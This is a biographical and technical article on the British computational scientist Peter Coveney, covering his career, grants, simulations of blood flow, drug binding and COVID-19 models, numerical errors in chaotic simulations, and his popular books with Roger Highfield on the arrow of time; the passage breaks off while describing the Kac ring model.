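# Peter Coveney: career, research, books and views on AI in science

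## Education, posts and honours

Peter Vivian Coveney (born 1958) is a British physical chemist who directs the Centre for Computational Science at University College London (UCL). He has used supercomputers to simulate oilfield fluids, blood flow and the binding of drugs to proteins. He also writes books for general readers with the science journalist Roger Highfield.

People listen to Coveney, a chemist, on artificial intelligence (AI) because he has spent most of his working life studying when computer predictions can be relied on, a question that AI has made more pressing. He was already applying neural networks to industrial problems in the 1990s. He now argues that AI trained on data alone is not reliable enough for science.

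Irreversibility and chaos, two ideas from physics, run through Coveney's career. Irreversibility is the fact that many processes, such as mixing or cooling, run in only one direction in time. This is a puzzle because Newton's laws of motion work equally well in reverse. A film of two atoms colliding looks just as plausible backwards, but a film of milk mixing into coffee looks absurd when reversed. Chaos is behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until detailed prediction fails. An initial error d₀ typically grows exponentially, to roughly d₀e^(λt) after a time t, where the constant λ measures how chaotic the system is. Better measurement therefore helps surprisingly little. If errors grow tenfold every second, knowing the starting state a million times more precisely adds only six seconds to the forecast.

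### Oxford, Princeton and Brussels

Coveney studied chemistry at Lincoln College, Oxford, from 1977 to 1981, where his teachers included the textbook writer Peter Atkins. According to a profile in Scientific Computing World, he spent the final year of his degree in the university's physics department, researching interactions between elementary particles inside two-atom molecules. He describes this as an unconventional project for a chemist. It won him a visiting fellowship in the physics department at Princeton (1981–82), where he explored particle physics before returning to Oxford and chemistry on a scholarship.

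Coveney wrote his doctoral thesis, *Semiclassical methods in scattering and spectroscopy* (1985), under the theoretical chemist Mark Child. Scattering is the deflection of particles when they collide, and spectroscopy is the study of the light that molecules absorb and emit. Quantum mechanics describes both, but solving its equations exactly quickly takes too much computation as the number of particles rises. Classical mechanics needs far less computation but leaves out wave effects. Semiclassical methods add these effects to a classical calculation. The chemist works out the paths that the particles would follow under Newton's laws, then gives each path a phase, an angle calculated from the momentum along it. Where two paths lead to the same outcome, their contributions reinforce or cancel each other as waves do.

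The same reasoning gives the energies a molecule can have. For two atoms vibrating against each other, the momentum integrated over one full vibration must equal (n + ½)h, where n is a whole number and h is Planck's constant. The approximation is good when the quantum wavelength is short compared with the distance over which the forces change.

From 1984 to 1987 Coveney also held a junior research fellowship at Keble College, Oxford. Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, gives these dates in *Peter Coveney*, its entry on him as a member. They overlap with the end of his doctorate and the two years in Brussels that followed.

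Coveney went there because he wanted to change fields. In a 2020 interview with the Fondation Wiener-Anspach, which supports exchanges with the Université libre de Bruxelles, he recalled reading the work of Ilya Prigogine and contacting him. Prigogine, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for research on systems far from equilibrium, suggested the foundation's fellowship, which paid for the first of the two years. When they met, Prigogine's first words were "You see, Einstein was wrong!", referring to the direction of time, which Einstein had been inclined to treat as an illusion.

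Prigogine thought that irreversibility had its roots in chaos, and Coveney worked on the proposed connection between the chaotic motion of particles and the larger-scale description of matter. He explained in the interview that a complete forecast for a chaotic system would require infinitely detailed knowledge of its starting state. Nobody has that, so physicists have to describe the system by probabilities. Not everyone accepts that this also explains the arrow of time, and in 1992 Coveney and the mathematician Oliver Penrose published an examination of whether the Brussels theory's formalism was valid. The practical need for probabilities is much less contentious. Coveney traces to it his later insistence that a single run of a chaotic simulation is unreliable and that researchers should run many and report the spread.

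He also learned a way of organising research from Prigogine's group, whose members worked on everything from cosmology to ant colonies, with thermodynamics and irreversibility as the common thread. "In a way I do the same," he told Fondation Wiener-Anspach about his own centre, which is just as mixed. One member of Prigogine's group, Jean-Pierre Boon, used lattice models of fluids, in which particles hop and collide on a grid. Coveney later based much of his own work on models of that family.

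### Bangor, Schlumberger and London

Permanent academic jobs were scarce in Britain in the 1980s, but Coveney found one as lecturer in physical chemistry at the University of Wales in Bangor (1987–90). Britain abolished tenure for new posts about six months after he arrived. While there, he wrote *The Arrow of Time* with Highfield and began consulting for Schlumberger, which supplies technology and services to oil producers.

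Coveney joined Schlumberger Cambridge Research, the company's laboratory, in 1991. Academia Europaea dates his time there from 1991 to 1998, while the curriculum vitae in Scientific Computing World gives 1990 to 1999, though the article it accompanies also gives 1991 as the year he joined. He became a computational scientist there. "I learned what was possible with computers," he told the magazine. Schlumberger had bought a Connection Machine, a computer built from many processors working in parallel, and Bruce Boghosian, a senior scientist at its manufacturer, Thinking Machines, came with it. He and Coveney developed lattice models of fluids on the machine and were still collaborating long afterwards.

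In industry, Coveney had the computing he asked for without writing grant applications, which universities can rarely offer. He also became interested in computational steering, which means changing the parameters of a simulation while it runs and watching the effect. This interest led to his first large academic project.

He had stayed involved with universities, supervising doctoral students at the nearby Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and holding a Wolfson-Harwell fellowship in theoretical physics at Oxford from 1996 to 1999. In 1999 Queen Mary, a college of the University of London, offered him a chair in physical chemistry, and he set up a Centre for Computational Science there to apply his approach to modelling to other fields, especially biomedicine.

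Coveney moved to UCL in 2002 with the same two titles, professor of physical chemistry and director of the Centre for Computational Science, and his research group moved with him. He speaks of having set up a centre at UCL, but it continues the earlier one, and the group had already existed for about three years. He told Scientific Computing World that he moved because UCL worked across disciplines and had close ties to several hospitals. The hospital ties became more important as his simulations shifted to the human body.

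At UCL, Coveney also became honorary professor of computer science in 2005, directed a network in computational life and medical sciences from 2010 to 2014, and more recently became associate director of the Advanced Research Computing Centre. Since 2010 he has also been professor adjunct at Yale's medical school, though he is a chemist without medical training.

### How the centre pays its way

A university centre of this kind depends on outside grants, which affects its choice of subject. Coveney told Fondation Wiener-Anspach that a computational theme is a good way to raise money because "nothing could be more current and trendy", and that a group can then use the theme to study many different things. The table lists the largest awards that Academia Europaea records under his leadership, with the dates originally planned.

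| Project | Funder | Planned dates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealityGrid | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (UK) | 2001–05 | £3.44 million |
| Virtual Physiological Human network | European Commission | 2008–12 | €8.00 million |
| Medical Bioinformatics | Medical Research Council (UK) | 2014–19 | £8.88 million |
| CompBioMed | European Commission | 2016–19 | €4.94 million |
| VECMA | European Commission | 2018–21 | €4.00 million |
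| CompBioMed2 | European Commission | 2019–23 | €8.00 million |

RealityGrid began while Coveney was at Queen Mary. It aimed to let scientists use several distant supercomputers as one resource and interact with a simulation as it ran, which extended the steering idea from Schlumberger to a national scale. The later projects are mostly medical. The Virtual Physiological Human network connected European groups that were modelling different parts of the body, and the two CompBioMed grants paid for a "centre of excellence" in the use of supercomputers for medicine. VECMA was more general. Its researchers built software for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ), which means checking that a code solves its equations correctly and that the equations fit reality, then working out how large the remaining error is. The project summary in CORDIS, the European Commission's database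 of research it funds, covers applications from nuclear fusion to migration.

A principal investigator leads a consortium, and most of these sums go to its other members. According to CORDIS, UCL's share of the funding for the Virtual Physiological Human network was €1,502,873, less than a fifth of the total. The rest went to universities, institutes and a hospital trust, in places from Auckland to Stockholm. CompBioMed2 had 15 partners, including the drug company Janssen.

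Some of the money goes to teaching and outreach as well as research. In CORDIS's *A Centre of Excellence in Computational Biomedicine*, the final report on the first CompBioMed grant, the consortium listed 83 scientific papers, 20 workshops, an IMAX film called *The Virtual Human*, and two UCL courses that had taught 245 medical and biomedical students to work with supercomputers.

Coveney's awards also include computer time. In 2018 the US Department of Energy gave one of his projects 80 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour) on Titan, then among the fastest machines in the world, and added time on its successor, Summit. European grants gave him access to similar machines. Coveney explained in the Royal Society of Chemistry's *CompBioMed* (2018) that modelling a whole organ or body needed machines that Britain did not have, and that most of those his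 team used were in Germany. He compared staying within British science to playing in the Premier League when he wanted to play in the Champions League.

The European Commission first rejected Coveney's €5 million application for CompBioMed, but he hired a lawyer and got the decision reversed. The immunologist Adrian Liston (2016), in *How one lab challenged a grant rejection and won €5 million*, reproduced the opening of a *Nature* news story about the appeal. The passage does not name the project, but CompBioMed is the only grant on Coveney's list that fits both the sum and the date. The Commission signed the CompBioMed agreement, for €4,938,216, on 3 June 2016, two months after the story appeared. Liston was uneasy about the result because he guessed that the money for a successful appeal would come out of the following year's budget and so lower everyone else's chances.

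### The Amsterdam chair

On 25 February 2019 Coveney became professor by special appointment of Applied High Performance Computing at the University of Amsterdam. By then his group depended heavily on European money, and Britain was leaving the European Union. In the Netherlands, outside bodies endow chairs of this type, and the Bèta Plus Foundation endowed his. Coveney already knew the university, which was a partner in CompBioMed and VECMA.

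When the University of Amsterdam announced the appointment, it said Coveney would develop codes for the largest existing supercomputers and for the coming "exascale" machines, which perform a billion billion operations per second. He would also build tools to help doctors make decisions.

Two years later, in early 2021, Coveney gave Fondation Wiener-Anspach a political reason for taking the chair. The European Union had moved its supercomputing programme into a new body, EuroHPC, which gets half its funds from the member countries that join. EuroHPC started after the 2016 referendum, and the British government had stayed out. Coveney said he needed "another hat" to go on working in the area, and he called the chair "a deliberate mitigation strategy". He said that nothing in his career had been as damaging as the threat to his European collaborations. He valued the two large projects he was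 then helping to run, the centre of excellence and VECMA, at around €16 million together. The listed awards for CompBioMed2 and VECMA total €12 million, so he was probably counting the first CompBioMed grant as well.

It is hard to judge whether the strategy worked. In April 2022 a consortium of 11 members, this time coordinated by the University of Amsterdam, applied to EuroHPC for a third phase, CompBioMed3. EuroHPC rejected the bid that August, scoring it 8 out of 15 against a threshold of 10. The evaluators thought the proposal would not advance significantly beyond the state of the art, a reason unrelated to Brexit. Three of the partners, not including Amsterdam, sued. The General Court of the European Union dismissed the case in its entirety (*Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber)*, 2026). The judges would not substitute their own view of the science for the evaluators', and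 asked only whether the applicants had shown the assessment to be implausible.

Coveney's present title at Amsterdam is uncertain. On 1 November 2025, the University of Amsterdam gave Derek Groen a chair with the same name and sponsor as Coveney's. Groen was previously a postdoctoral researcher at UCL and technical manager of VECMA. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Peter Coveney*, a speaker biography from 2025, lists Coveney as Professor of Quantum Computing at Amsterdam, whereas a biography for the same meeting two years earlier listed him in the old chair.

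The new title, which comes from the conference biography, would suit his recent work, part of which concerns whether quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones at calculating the structure of molecules. But his entry in the University of Amsterdam's register of professors, *prof. dr. P.V. Coveney*, lists only the 2019 appointment, with no end date and no chair in quantum computing. Academia Europaea dates the old chair "2019 - 2014", presumably a mistake for 2024. He probably held the special chair for five years and has kept some connection with the university since.

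### Advisory work and honours

Coveney's research needs the world's largest computers, and he has served on committees to argue for them. He admitted to Scientific Computing World that committees were taking time from his science, but said that "we have no choice other than to argue our case". From 2005 to 2015 he chaired the steering panel of the UK Collaborative Computational Projects, through which British researchers jointly write and maintain simulation codes and train people to use them. According to a 2015 presentation on the website of RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, the projects produced about 500 papers a year.

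Coveney was a founding member of the government's E-Infrastructure Leadership Council (2012–17), which dealt with computing facilities for research and industry. In 2012–13, nominated by the medical academy, he served as an expert for the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology on data, algorithms and modelling. Academia Europaea says the council's work led to the creation of the Alan Turing Institute, now Britain's national institute for data science and AI, though it is impossible to say how much credit belongs to any one adviser.

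Coveney became a fellow of the Royal Society of Chemistry in 1996 and of the Institute of Physics in 1997, reflecting early work divided evenly between the two subjects. He is also a member of Academia Europaea. The Royal Academy of Engineering elected him in 2022. The academy's *Professor Peter Vivian Coveney FREng* cites his contributions to fields from chemical engineering to biomedicine and his use of supercomputers to do research "at unprecedented space and time scales". It also cites his leadership of large collaborations in Britain, Europe and the United States, and his "advocacy and enablement", which includes his committee work and fundraising.

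Most of his prizes are for supercomputing, and they are concentrated in the years after RealityGrid began. At the annual Supercomputing conference in the United States, he won the HPC Challenge Award in 2003 and the first HPC Analytics Challenge Award in 2005. The International Supercomputing Conference in Germany gave him awards for data management in 2004 and for life sciences in 2006. He won two more in 2008 from TeraGrid, the network of American research computers that Boghosian had helped him gain access to. In 2018 he won the International Scalable Computing Challenge of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Several of these awards are competitions in which teams show what they can do with a large computer, so they reflect his group's computing skill more than the scientific importance of any one result.

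The oldest prize on the list, and the one most directly related to AI, is the Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence Award, which Coveney received in 1996. That year he and two colleagues also published a paper on using neural networks to predict the quality of oilfield cements. The award came from the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which runs the Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence conference. The University of Amsterdam mistakenly attributes it to the similarly named American Association for the Advancement of Science.

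## Research: simulating fluids, blood flow and molecules

### Predicting cement from its spectrum

In the 1990s, Coveney applied neural networks to a practical problem at Schlumberger. Drillers pump cement slurry down a well to fill the gap between the steel pipe and the rock. The slurry has to stay liquid until it is in place and then set. Its thickening time, which is how long it stays pumpable, varies between batches of cement, and the chemistry is too complicated to calculate from first principles.

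In *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Predict the Quality and Performance*, Coveney, Fletcher and Hughes (1996) fed neural networks the infrared spectrum of the dry powder. The spectrum records how strongly the material absorbs infrared light at each frequency, which depends on its chemical bonds. A neural network multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match laboratory measurements on known samples. The trained networks predicted thickening times with an uncertainty of less than 10 per cent. They also predicted composition and the spread of particle sizes, with errors a little larger than those of direct measurement. The method was beginning to be used commercially in quality control.

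Coveney's group later applied neural networks to ceramics and described the result as a "Baconian" model, built from data, rather than a "Popperian" one, which starts from a theory. A Baconian model of cement contains no cement chemistry, so there is little reason to trust it on a powder very different from its training samples. This limitation is tolerable in quality control, where the next batch usually resembles the last. Most of Coveney's other research starts from physical laws.

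### Blood flow on a grid

Engineers usually simulate a liquid by solving the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. For a liquid that hardly compresses, such as blood, their programs typically have to calculate the pressure everywhere at once at each time step, which is hard to divide among thousands of processors. The lattice-Boltzmann method computes the same flow using simpler rules that involve only neighbouring points.

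It fills the space with a regular grid of points. In the version that Coveney's group now uses, the computer stores 19 numbers at each point. Each number is a population of imaginary particles: one population at rest, six heading for the nearest neighbours and twelve heading for diagonal neighbours. Every time step has two parts:

1. **Collision.** The program adds up the populations at a point to get the fluid's density and velocity there. It calculates what the 19 populations would be if a fluid with that density and velocity were in equilibrium, then moves the actual populations part of the way towards those values.
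2. **Streaming.** Each population moves to the neighbouring point that it was heading for.

In symbols, the two parts together are

f_i(x + c_iΔt, t + Δt) = f_i(x, t) − (Δt/τ)[f_i(x, t) − f_i^eq(x, t)],

where f_i is the population moving with velocity c_i, f_i^eq is its equilibrium value and τ is the relaxation time. A longer relaxation time makes a thicker fluid: in grid units the viscosity is (τ − ½)/3. As long as the fluid moves much more slowly than sound, its density and velocity follow the Navier–Stokes equations.

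Collision uses only the numbers stored at one point, and streaming involves only neighbouring points. A supercomputer can therefore divide the fluid among thousands of processors, which exchange data only about the edges of their pieces. Graphics processors (GPUs) are particularly good at this work because they perform the same operation on many numbers at once.

Coveney's group applies the method to blood vessels with HemeLB, an open-source program. Researchers first reconstruct the vessel walls from CT or magnetic resonance scans, then fill the inside with grid points and impose a heartbeat at the inlet. There are too many vessels beyond each outlet to include, so a "Windkessel" model represents them as a resistance R and an elastic reservoir of capacity C. The flow Q through the outlet then determines the pressure P there by the equation C dP/dt + P/R = Q.

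Successive versions of HemeLB have run on more powerful computers. *Analyzing and Modeling the Performance of the HemeLB Lattice-Boltzmann Simulation Environment* (2012) reports that it ran on 32,768 processor cores in Edinburgh and updated 29.5 billion grid points per second. Zacharoudiou, McCullough and Coveney (2022), in *Development and performance of a HemeLB GPU code for human-scale blood flow*, introduced a version for NVIDIA's GPUs. The latest version also runs on AMD and Intel chips. Xue, Zacharoudiou and Coveney (2026), in *Exascale-ready HemeLB for large-eddy simulation of full-human arterial blood flow*, tested it on up to 8,192 nodes (32,768 GPUs) of Frontier, an American exascale computer. It made about 11 trillion updates per second in a straight pipe and about 6 trillion in the branching arteries at the base of the brain, which is roughly 200 times the 2012 rate.

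In simulations of the brain arteries, performance rose in proportion to the number of nodes up to 512, but at 1,024 nodes it was below three-quarters of the ideal. At that point, each GPU had too few grid points to keep it busy while data travelled between nodes.

Grid spacing affects computing time more than the speed of the machine does. Halving the spacing requires eight times as many points and twice as many time steps, so computing time rises sixteenfold. At a spacing of 20 micrometres, fine enough to follow the smallest eddies in the aorta, a simulation of the whole body's arteries needs 37 billion points. Xue and colleagues estimate that simulating one heartbeat at this spacing would take nearly all of Frontier about an hour, an estimate they call optimistic.

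Their remedy is large-eddy simulation, which uses a coarser grid and adds extra viscosity to represent the effect of eddies too small for the grid to capture. Making the spacing five times larger reduces the computation by a factor of 5⁴, or 625. The team computed the flow from head to feet using a grid of 295 million points with 432 outlets. Simulating each heartbeat took about eight hours on two nodes of Frontier. The pressure pulse grew as it travelled from the aorta to the feet, and the flow in the legs had three phases, as ultrasound shows in real legs.

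To check the shortcut, the team compared coarse and fine grids in an aorta with a narrowing. The average pressure differed by at most 0.75 mmHg, less than 1 per cent. This is good agreement, but only between two simulations of the aorta. The check does not cover the smallest arteries in the full-body model, which are 400 micrometres across, only four grid spacings. The body is a standard anatomical model from Duke University, assembled from several sources. Simulating a particular patient would also mean calibrating the outlets and repeating the run many times with varied inputs, which is the main reason the team wanted each run to use little computing power.

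### Drug binding and the need for many runs

Coveney's work on drugs provides the clearest case for repeated runs. A drug usually acts by binding to a protein, and chemists measure binding strength as a free energy. At body temperature, a difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole means a tenfold difference in binding strength. A calculation that is wrong by two or three kilocalories per mole is therefore useless for choosing between similar drugs.

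Molecular dynamics calculates the binding from the motion of the atoms. A program places the protein, the drug and the surrounding water in a virtual box. It works out the force on every atom from a "force field", a set of formulas for how atoms attract and repel each other. It then uses Newton's laws to calculate how each atom moves over a step of one or two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), and repeats the procedure millions of times.

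The atoms move chaotically, so runs with slightly different starting velocities soon produce different arrangements. The free energy depends on an average over all the arrangements the molecules would take over a very long time. A single run of practical length samples only a small part of them, so its result depends partly on chance. In *High-throughput Binding Affinity Calculations at Extreme Scales* (2017), Coveney and his collaborators wrote that their work had revealed "how completely unreliable single simulation based approaches are".

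They instead run an ensemble of many copies of the simulation, called replicas, each with its own random starting velocities. They average the results, and the scatter among the replicas gives the error bar. If N independent runs have a standard deviation s, the error of their average is s/√N. If the standard deviation were 2 kilocalories per mole, one run could not reliably separate two drugs whose strengths differ tenfold, but 25 runs would reduce the error to 0.4. The replicas do not need to communicate, so a large enough machine can run them all at once in about the time it takes to run one.

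The group has two standard procedures, which *Concurrent and Adaptive Extreme Scale Binding Free Energy Calculations* (2018) sets side by side. ESMACS estimates how strongly a single drug binds, treating the water as a continuous medium in the final energy calculation. TIES estimates the difference between two similar drugs by turning one into the other inside the computer. A parameter λ runs from 0 (the first drug) to 1 (the second). At each of a series of values of λ, the researchers run a set of replicas and average the rate at which the energy H changes with λ. Adding up these averages gives the free energy of the change,

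ΔG = ∫₀¹ ⟨∂H/∂λ⟩ dλ.

They do this once with the drug in the protein and once with it in water. Subtracting one result from the other gives the difference in binding.

Ensembles remove only some of the error. The 2017 paper attributes most of the variance in the results to fluctuations between runs, and less to the force field. But variance measures only scatter, and a faulty force field may push every replica in the same direction, making the average precise but wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification in Classical Molecular Dynamics* (2020) argues more carefully for TIES, saying that researchers can see what systematic error remains once the random error is small and known. In the paper's example, a mutation in the protein FGFR-1 kinase that affects how well drugs work, the group used ensembles to put error bars on the free energies and to compare results from different software and hardware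 for the same change.

### CovidSim

In 2020 Coveney applied the same thinking to epidemiology. CovidSim, developed by Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London, simulates individuals who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Its results appeared in March 2020 in Report 9. Nguyen (2024) describes epidemiological models as a major, if not the primary, source of evidence for Britain's decision to lock down, and singles out that report. After the report appeared, the Royal Society asked Coveney's VECMA project to examine CovidSim's code.

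VECMA's VVUQ software chooses sets of input values, writes an input file for each, sends the runs to a supercomputer and collects the results. It then calculates the fraction of the variance in the output that comes from each input, called a Sobol index. This is difficult because it takes so many runs. In *VECMAtk* (2020), which describes the software, an analysis of a different COVID-19 model needed 15,121 runs to cover just six inputs.

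CovidSim has 940 inputs. With help from the Imperial group, the team picked out 60 that seemed important, and trial runs reduced these to 19. Testing five values for each of the 19 would still make 19 trillion combinations. The team therefore used an adaptive method, which starts with a single value for every input, tests where trying more values changes the result most, and adds runs only there. It needed 3,000 runs for each of two lockdown scenarios.

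Three inputs accounted for half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), the delay before an infected person isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The model also magnified the uncertainty in its inputs, which varied by about 20 per cent of their average values, whereas predicted deaths varied by 61 per cent in the stricter scenario and 39 per cent in the looser one.

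For the stricter scenario, Report 9 gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The ensemble's average was almost double that, with a small chance of a toll five or six times as high. "This is not a reason to disregard modelling," Coveney said in *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* (2020), an announcement from CWI, a Dutch research institute that worked on the study. He wanted governments to receive a range of outcomes with probabilities, as they do from weather forecasters.

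Ferguson replied in a Science Museum interview with Coveney's co-author (Highfield, in *Coronavirus*). He said that up to 800 of the inputs only describe things such as the population, household sizes and hospital demand, and that the core of the model has six or seven. He said the lopsided spread of outcomes "was not a surprise to us" because it happens when a lockdown interrupts exponential growth. His group was by then using probability distributions for its key inputs, and the government's advisers were combining the results of several models. Coveney answered that combining models has limited value until researchers have measured the uncertainty of each one.

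Coveney was right that a single number hid a wide range, and Ferguson's change of method suggests that he largely agreed. But an ensemble may not have given a good forecast in March. Neither of the team's two distributions matched the recorded deaths well. Ferguson said that the British epidemic was more advanced than anyone had realised when Report 9 appeared, and the study likewise concluded that it must have begun earlier than the report assumed. Varying 19 other inputs does not correct that error in the scenario. Speed also mattered. Graeme Ackland, who helped lead the Royal Society's modelling initiative, writes in the University of Edinburgh's *COVID‑19 Modelling & Epidemiological Analysis* that "a good model now is better than a perfect model too late".

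### When the arithmetic goes wrong

Researchers who use ensembles also assume that the computer follows the equations well enough for the averages to be right, even if no single run is. In 2019 Coveney, Boghosian and Hongyan Wang of Tufts University questioned this assumption using the Bernoulli map, one of the simplest chaotic systems. The map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so any small error doubles at each step.

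Computers store numbers in binary, where doubling moves every digit one place to the left. Take 0.8125, which is 0.1101 in binary. The successive results are 0.101, 0.01, 0.1 and 0, and every result after that is 0. A single-precision number, the common 32-bit format, has 24 significant binary digits, so if it lies between 0.5 and 1, it reaches zero within 24 steps. Smaller numbers take longer because they begin with a run of zeros, but all reach zero within 149 steps. The computer makes no rounding errors along the way, yet its long-run average is 0. Under the true map, the average is ½ for almost every real number, because the number's endless digits never settle into a pattern and its sequence goes on for ever, spreading evenly between 0 and 1.

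Specialists already knew about this case, as *When Chaos Meets Computers* notes. *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019) replaced the 2 with other multipliers. For every even whole number, the long-run behaviour was completely wrong, since each multiplication still strips a binary digit from the end. Odd multipliers do not strip digits and did better, but their errors were about a hundred times larger than rounding would explain. The results for multipliers that are not whole numbers are the most troubling because they look plausible, even though the computed averages were wrong by up to 14 per cent.

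Boghosian told Tufts Now (2019) that 64-bit double precision would not solve the problem. Physics World's *Computational ‘pathology’ could hamper climate and fusion simulations* listed simulations of fusion reactors and the climate among those that could be at risk, though the research paper included no tests of either. The University of Amsterdam (2019) said more research was needed to find out how much trouble such errors cause in everyday scientific computing.

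Some of that research has come from Coveney's own centre. In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) followed all 1,065,353,217 single-precision numbers between 0 and 1 through four chaotic maps, then did the same with fewer digits. They found that rounding merges paths that ought to separate. Once two paths land on the same stored number, they stay together, so the simulation visits fewer and fewer numbers. In the logistic map, which replaces x by 4x(1 − x), more than 99.9 per cent of the numbers could no longer be reached after 100 steps.

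The table gives their results for that map with ordinary rounding. The error is how far, on average, the computed distribution would have to shift to match the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Significant binary digits | Steps before a correct starting distribution is off by 0.01 | Smallest error from an even starting distribution | Steps at which that error occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 381 | 0.0005 | 95 |
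| 11 | 12 | 0.005 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.03 | 4 |

Running for longer eventually makes the answer worse. With 24 digits, the long-run error was about 200 times the minimum. Adding digits doesn't always reduce the long-run error, which was larger with 24 digits than with 23. Rounding up or down at random, a common remedy, helped greatly in some cases and did harm in others. Ah-Weng and Coveney conclude that researchers should prefer many short runs to one long one, which is their second argument for ensembles.

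They also concede that reduced precision has given good results in weather and climate models. Those models track a huge number of variables, so the computer has vastly more states to move through and may take far longer to run out of them. The Bernoulli result proves there is a danger in very simple systems, but whether it extends to large ones is still an open question. That question has become more pressing because chip makers now design for AI, which tolerates low precision. Between two recent generations of its hardware, NVIDIA cut double-precision speed by about 97 per cent and raised 4-bit speed by half.

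### Quantum computing

Boghosian told Tufts Now that quantum computers would not remove this problem if programmers kept using the same floating-point format for real numbers. Coveney is interested in quantum computers mainly for chemistry. To calculate a molecule's structure exactly, a chemist has to consider every way its electrons can occupy the available orbitals. Each place for an electron is either full or empty, so n places allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and ordinary computers soon run out of memory. In principle, n quantum bits can represent all the combinations at once. But current machines are noisy and each measurement gives a random outcome, so researchers have to estimate a molecule's energy from many measurements and include an error bar.

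## The books, and the partnership with Roger Highfield

Roger Highfield, Coveney's co-author on three popular books, was born in Wales in 1958. Like Coveney, he is an Oxford chemist. He took his doctorate in 1983 on neutron scattering, in which researchers fire neutrons at a material and work out its structure from how the neutrons bounce off. He was science editor of *The Daily Telegraph* for more than 20 years and edited *New Scientist* from 2008 to 2011. He then joined the Science Museum Group, which runs several British museums, and became its science director in 2019. On his website, he describes himself as 80 per cent museum executive and 20 per cent author, journalist and broadcaster.

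Coveney and Highfield overlapped at Oxford as chemistry students. Publishers Weekly's reviewer of *Frontiers of Complexity* introduced them as a scientist and a journalist. Those descriptions fit their jobs, but Highfield has also put his name to their technical arguments, from a letter to *Nature* in 1991 to a medical journal article in 2025. He has written with other scientists too, including Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep. His book with Wilmut was about Wilmut's own field, whereas his books with Coveney range far beyond Coveney's research.

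### The Arrow of Time

*The Arrow of Time* came out in 1990 with a foreword by Prigogine, whose ideas Coveney had worked on in Brussels. It was a Sunday Times top ten bestseller, and The New York Times named it a notable book of 1991.

Coveney and Highfield wanted an objective explanation of irreversibility. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of *The Arrow of Time* (1991), they show that Einstein's relativity and quantum mechanics, like Newton's laws, work equally well with time running backwards. The second law of thermodynamics works in only one direction of time, because it states that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside, so milk mixed into coffee has far more entropy than milk in a separate layer.

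Much of the book is about order that appears despite the second law, such as chemical mixtures that change colour at regular intervals, slime moulds and developing embryos. Prigogine's explanation starts by splitting any change in a system's entropy into two parts,

dS = d_iS + d_eS,

where d_iS is the entropy that the system produces and d_eS is the entropy it exchanges with its surroundings. The second law requires only that d_iS is never negative. A system with a steady supply of energy or matter can export entropy faster than it produces it, and so become more ordered.

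This explains how order can form while time runs forwards, but not why time has a direction. To explain the direction, Coveney and Highfield used Prigogine's argument from chaos, in which physicists follow a spread of probabilities instead of a single path, and the spread evolves towards equilibrium. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *The Arrow of Time* admired the chapters on quantum mechanics but thought this solution, "plucked like a rabbit from the hat of chaos theory", lacked similarly strong proofs.

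### Huw Price's objection

Huw Price, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, attacked the same step in *Nature* on 22 November 1990. He argued that if chaos prevents anyone from calculating the future exactly, it also prevents them from calculating the past exactly. Chaos may replace determinism with indeterminism, but both work in both directions in time. For Price, the real question is why the early universe had such low entropy.

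Coveney and Highfield (1991) replied in their letter to *Nature*, *The arrow of time*, that some highly unstable systems do break the symmetry. They named two mathematical classes, K flows and Bernoulli automorphisms, whose behaviour is in a precise sense as unpredictable as a series of coin tosses. For these systems, mathematicians can define a quantity resembling entropy that always increases. The usual definitions of entropy ignore fine detail, and entropy defined that way can sometimes fall. They said their approach avoided this problem.

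The baker's map, a standard example, shows how much this reply establishes. The map stretches a square of dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. With repetition, a spot of dye spreads into ever thinner horizontal layers until the dough looks evenly coloured. Running the procedure backwards from the same spot spreads the dye into thin vertical stripes, and the dough again looks evenly coloured. There is a quantity that always rises in the forward direction, but swapping height and width turns it into one that always rises in the backward direction. The same symmetry holds for the two classes in the letter, since a K flow run in reverse is still a K flow.

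The Brussels school justified preferring one direction of time by arguing that nobody could prepare starting states that would evolve the other way, because doing so would take infinite information. But preparing a state means acting on it before observing what happens, so the argument already assumes a difference between before and after.

Price made the general version of this point in his reply, which *Nature* ran beneath Coveney and Highfield's letter. His argument covers any theory that calculates a system's state at one time, t₁, from its state at another, t₀. If the theory gives the same answer whether t₁ is later or earlier than t₀, it has no arrow of time, and if it gives different answers, it must already treat past and future differently, so someone built the arrow in. Price added that this holds whatever mathematics the theory uses. The philosopher of science Vassilios Karakostas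 later examined the Brussels school's quantum theory in detail and likewise concluded that it tacitly assumes the irreversibility it is supposed to explain.

Irreversible behaviour does not require chaos. The Belgian physicist Jean Bricmont makes this point with a model devised by the mathematician Mark Kac. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, where he uses it, criticises the popular books that Prigogine wrote with the philosopher Isabelle Stengers. In the model, a ring has n places, each holding a white or black ball, and a fraction μ of the gaps between places carry a mark. At every step, all the balls move one place clockwise, and any ball that crosses a mark changes colour.

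Start with every ball white. For nearly all ways of placing the marks on a very large ring, the fraction of white balls minus the fraction of black ones after t steps is close to

(1 − 2μ)^t.

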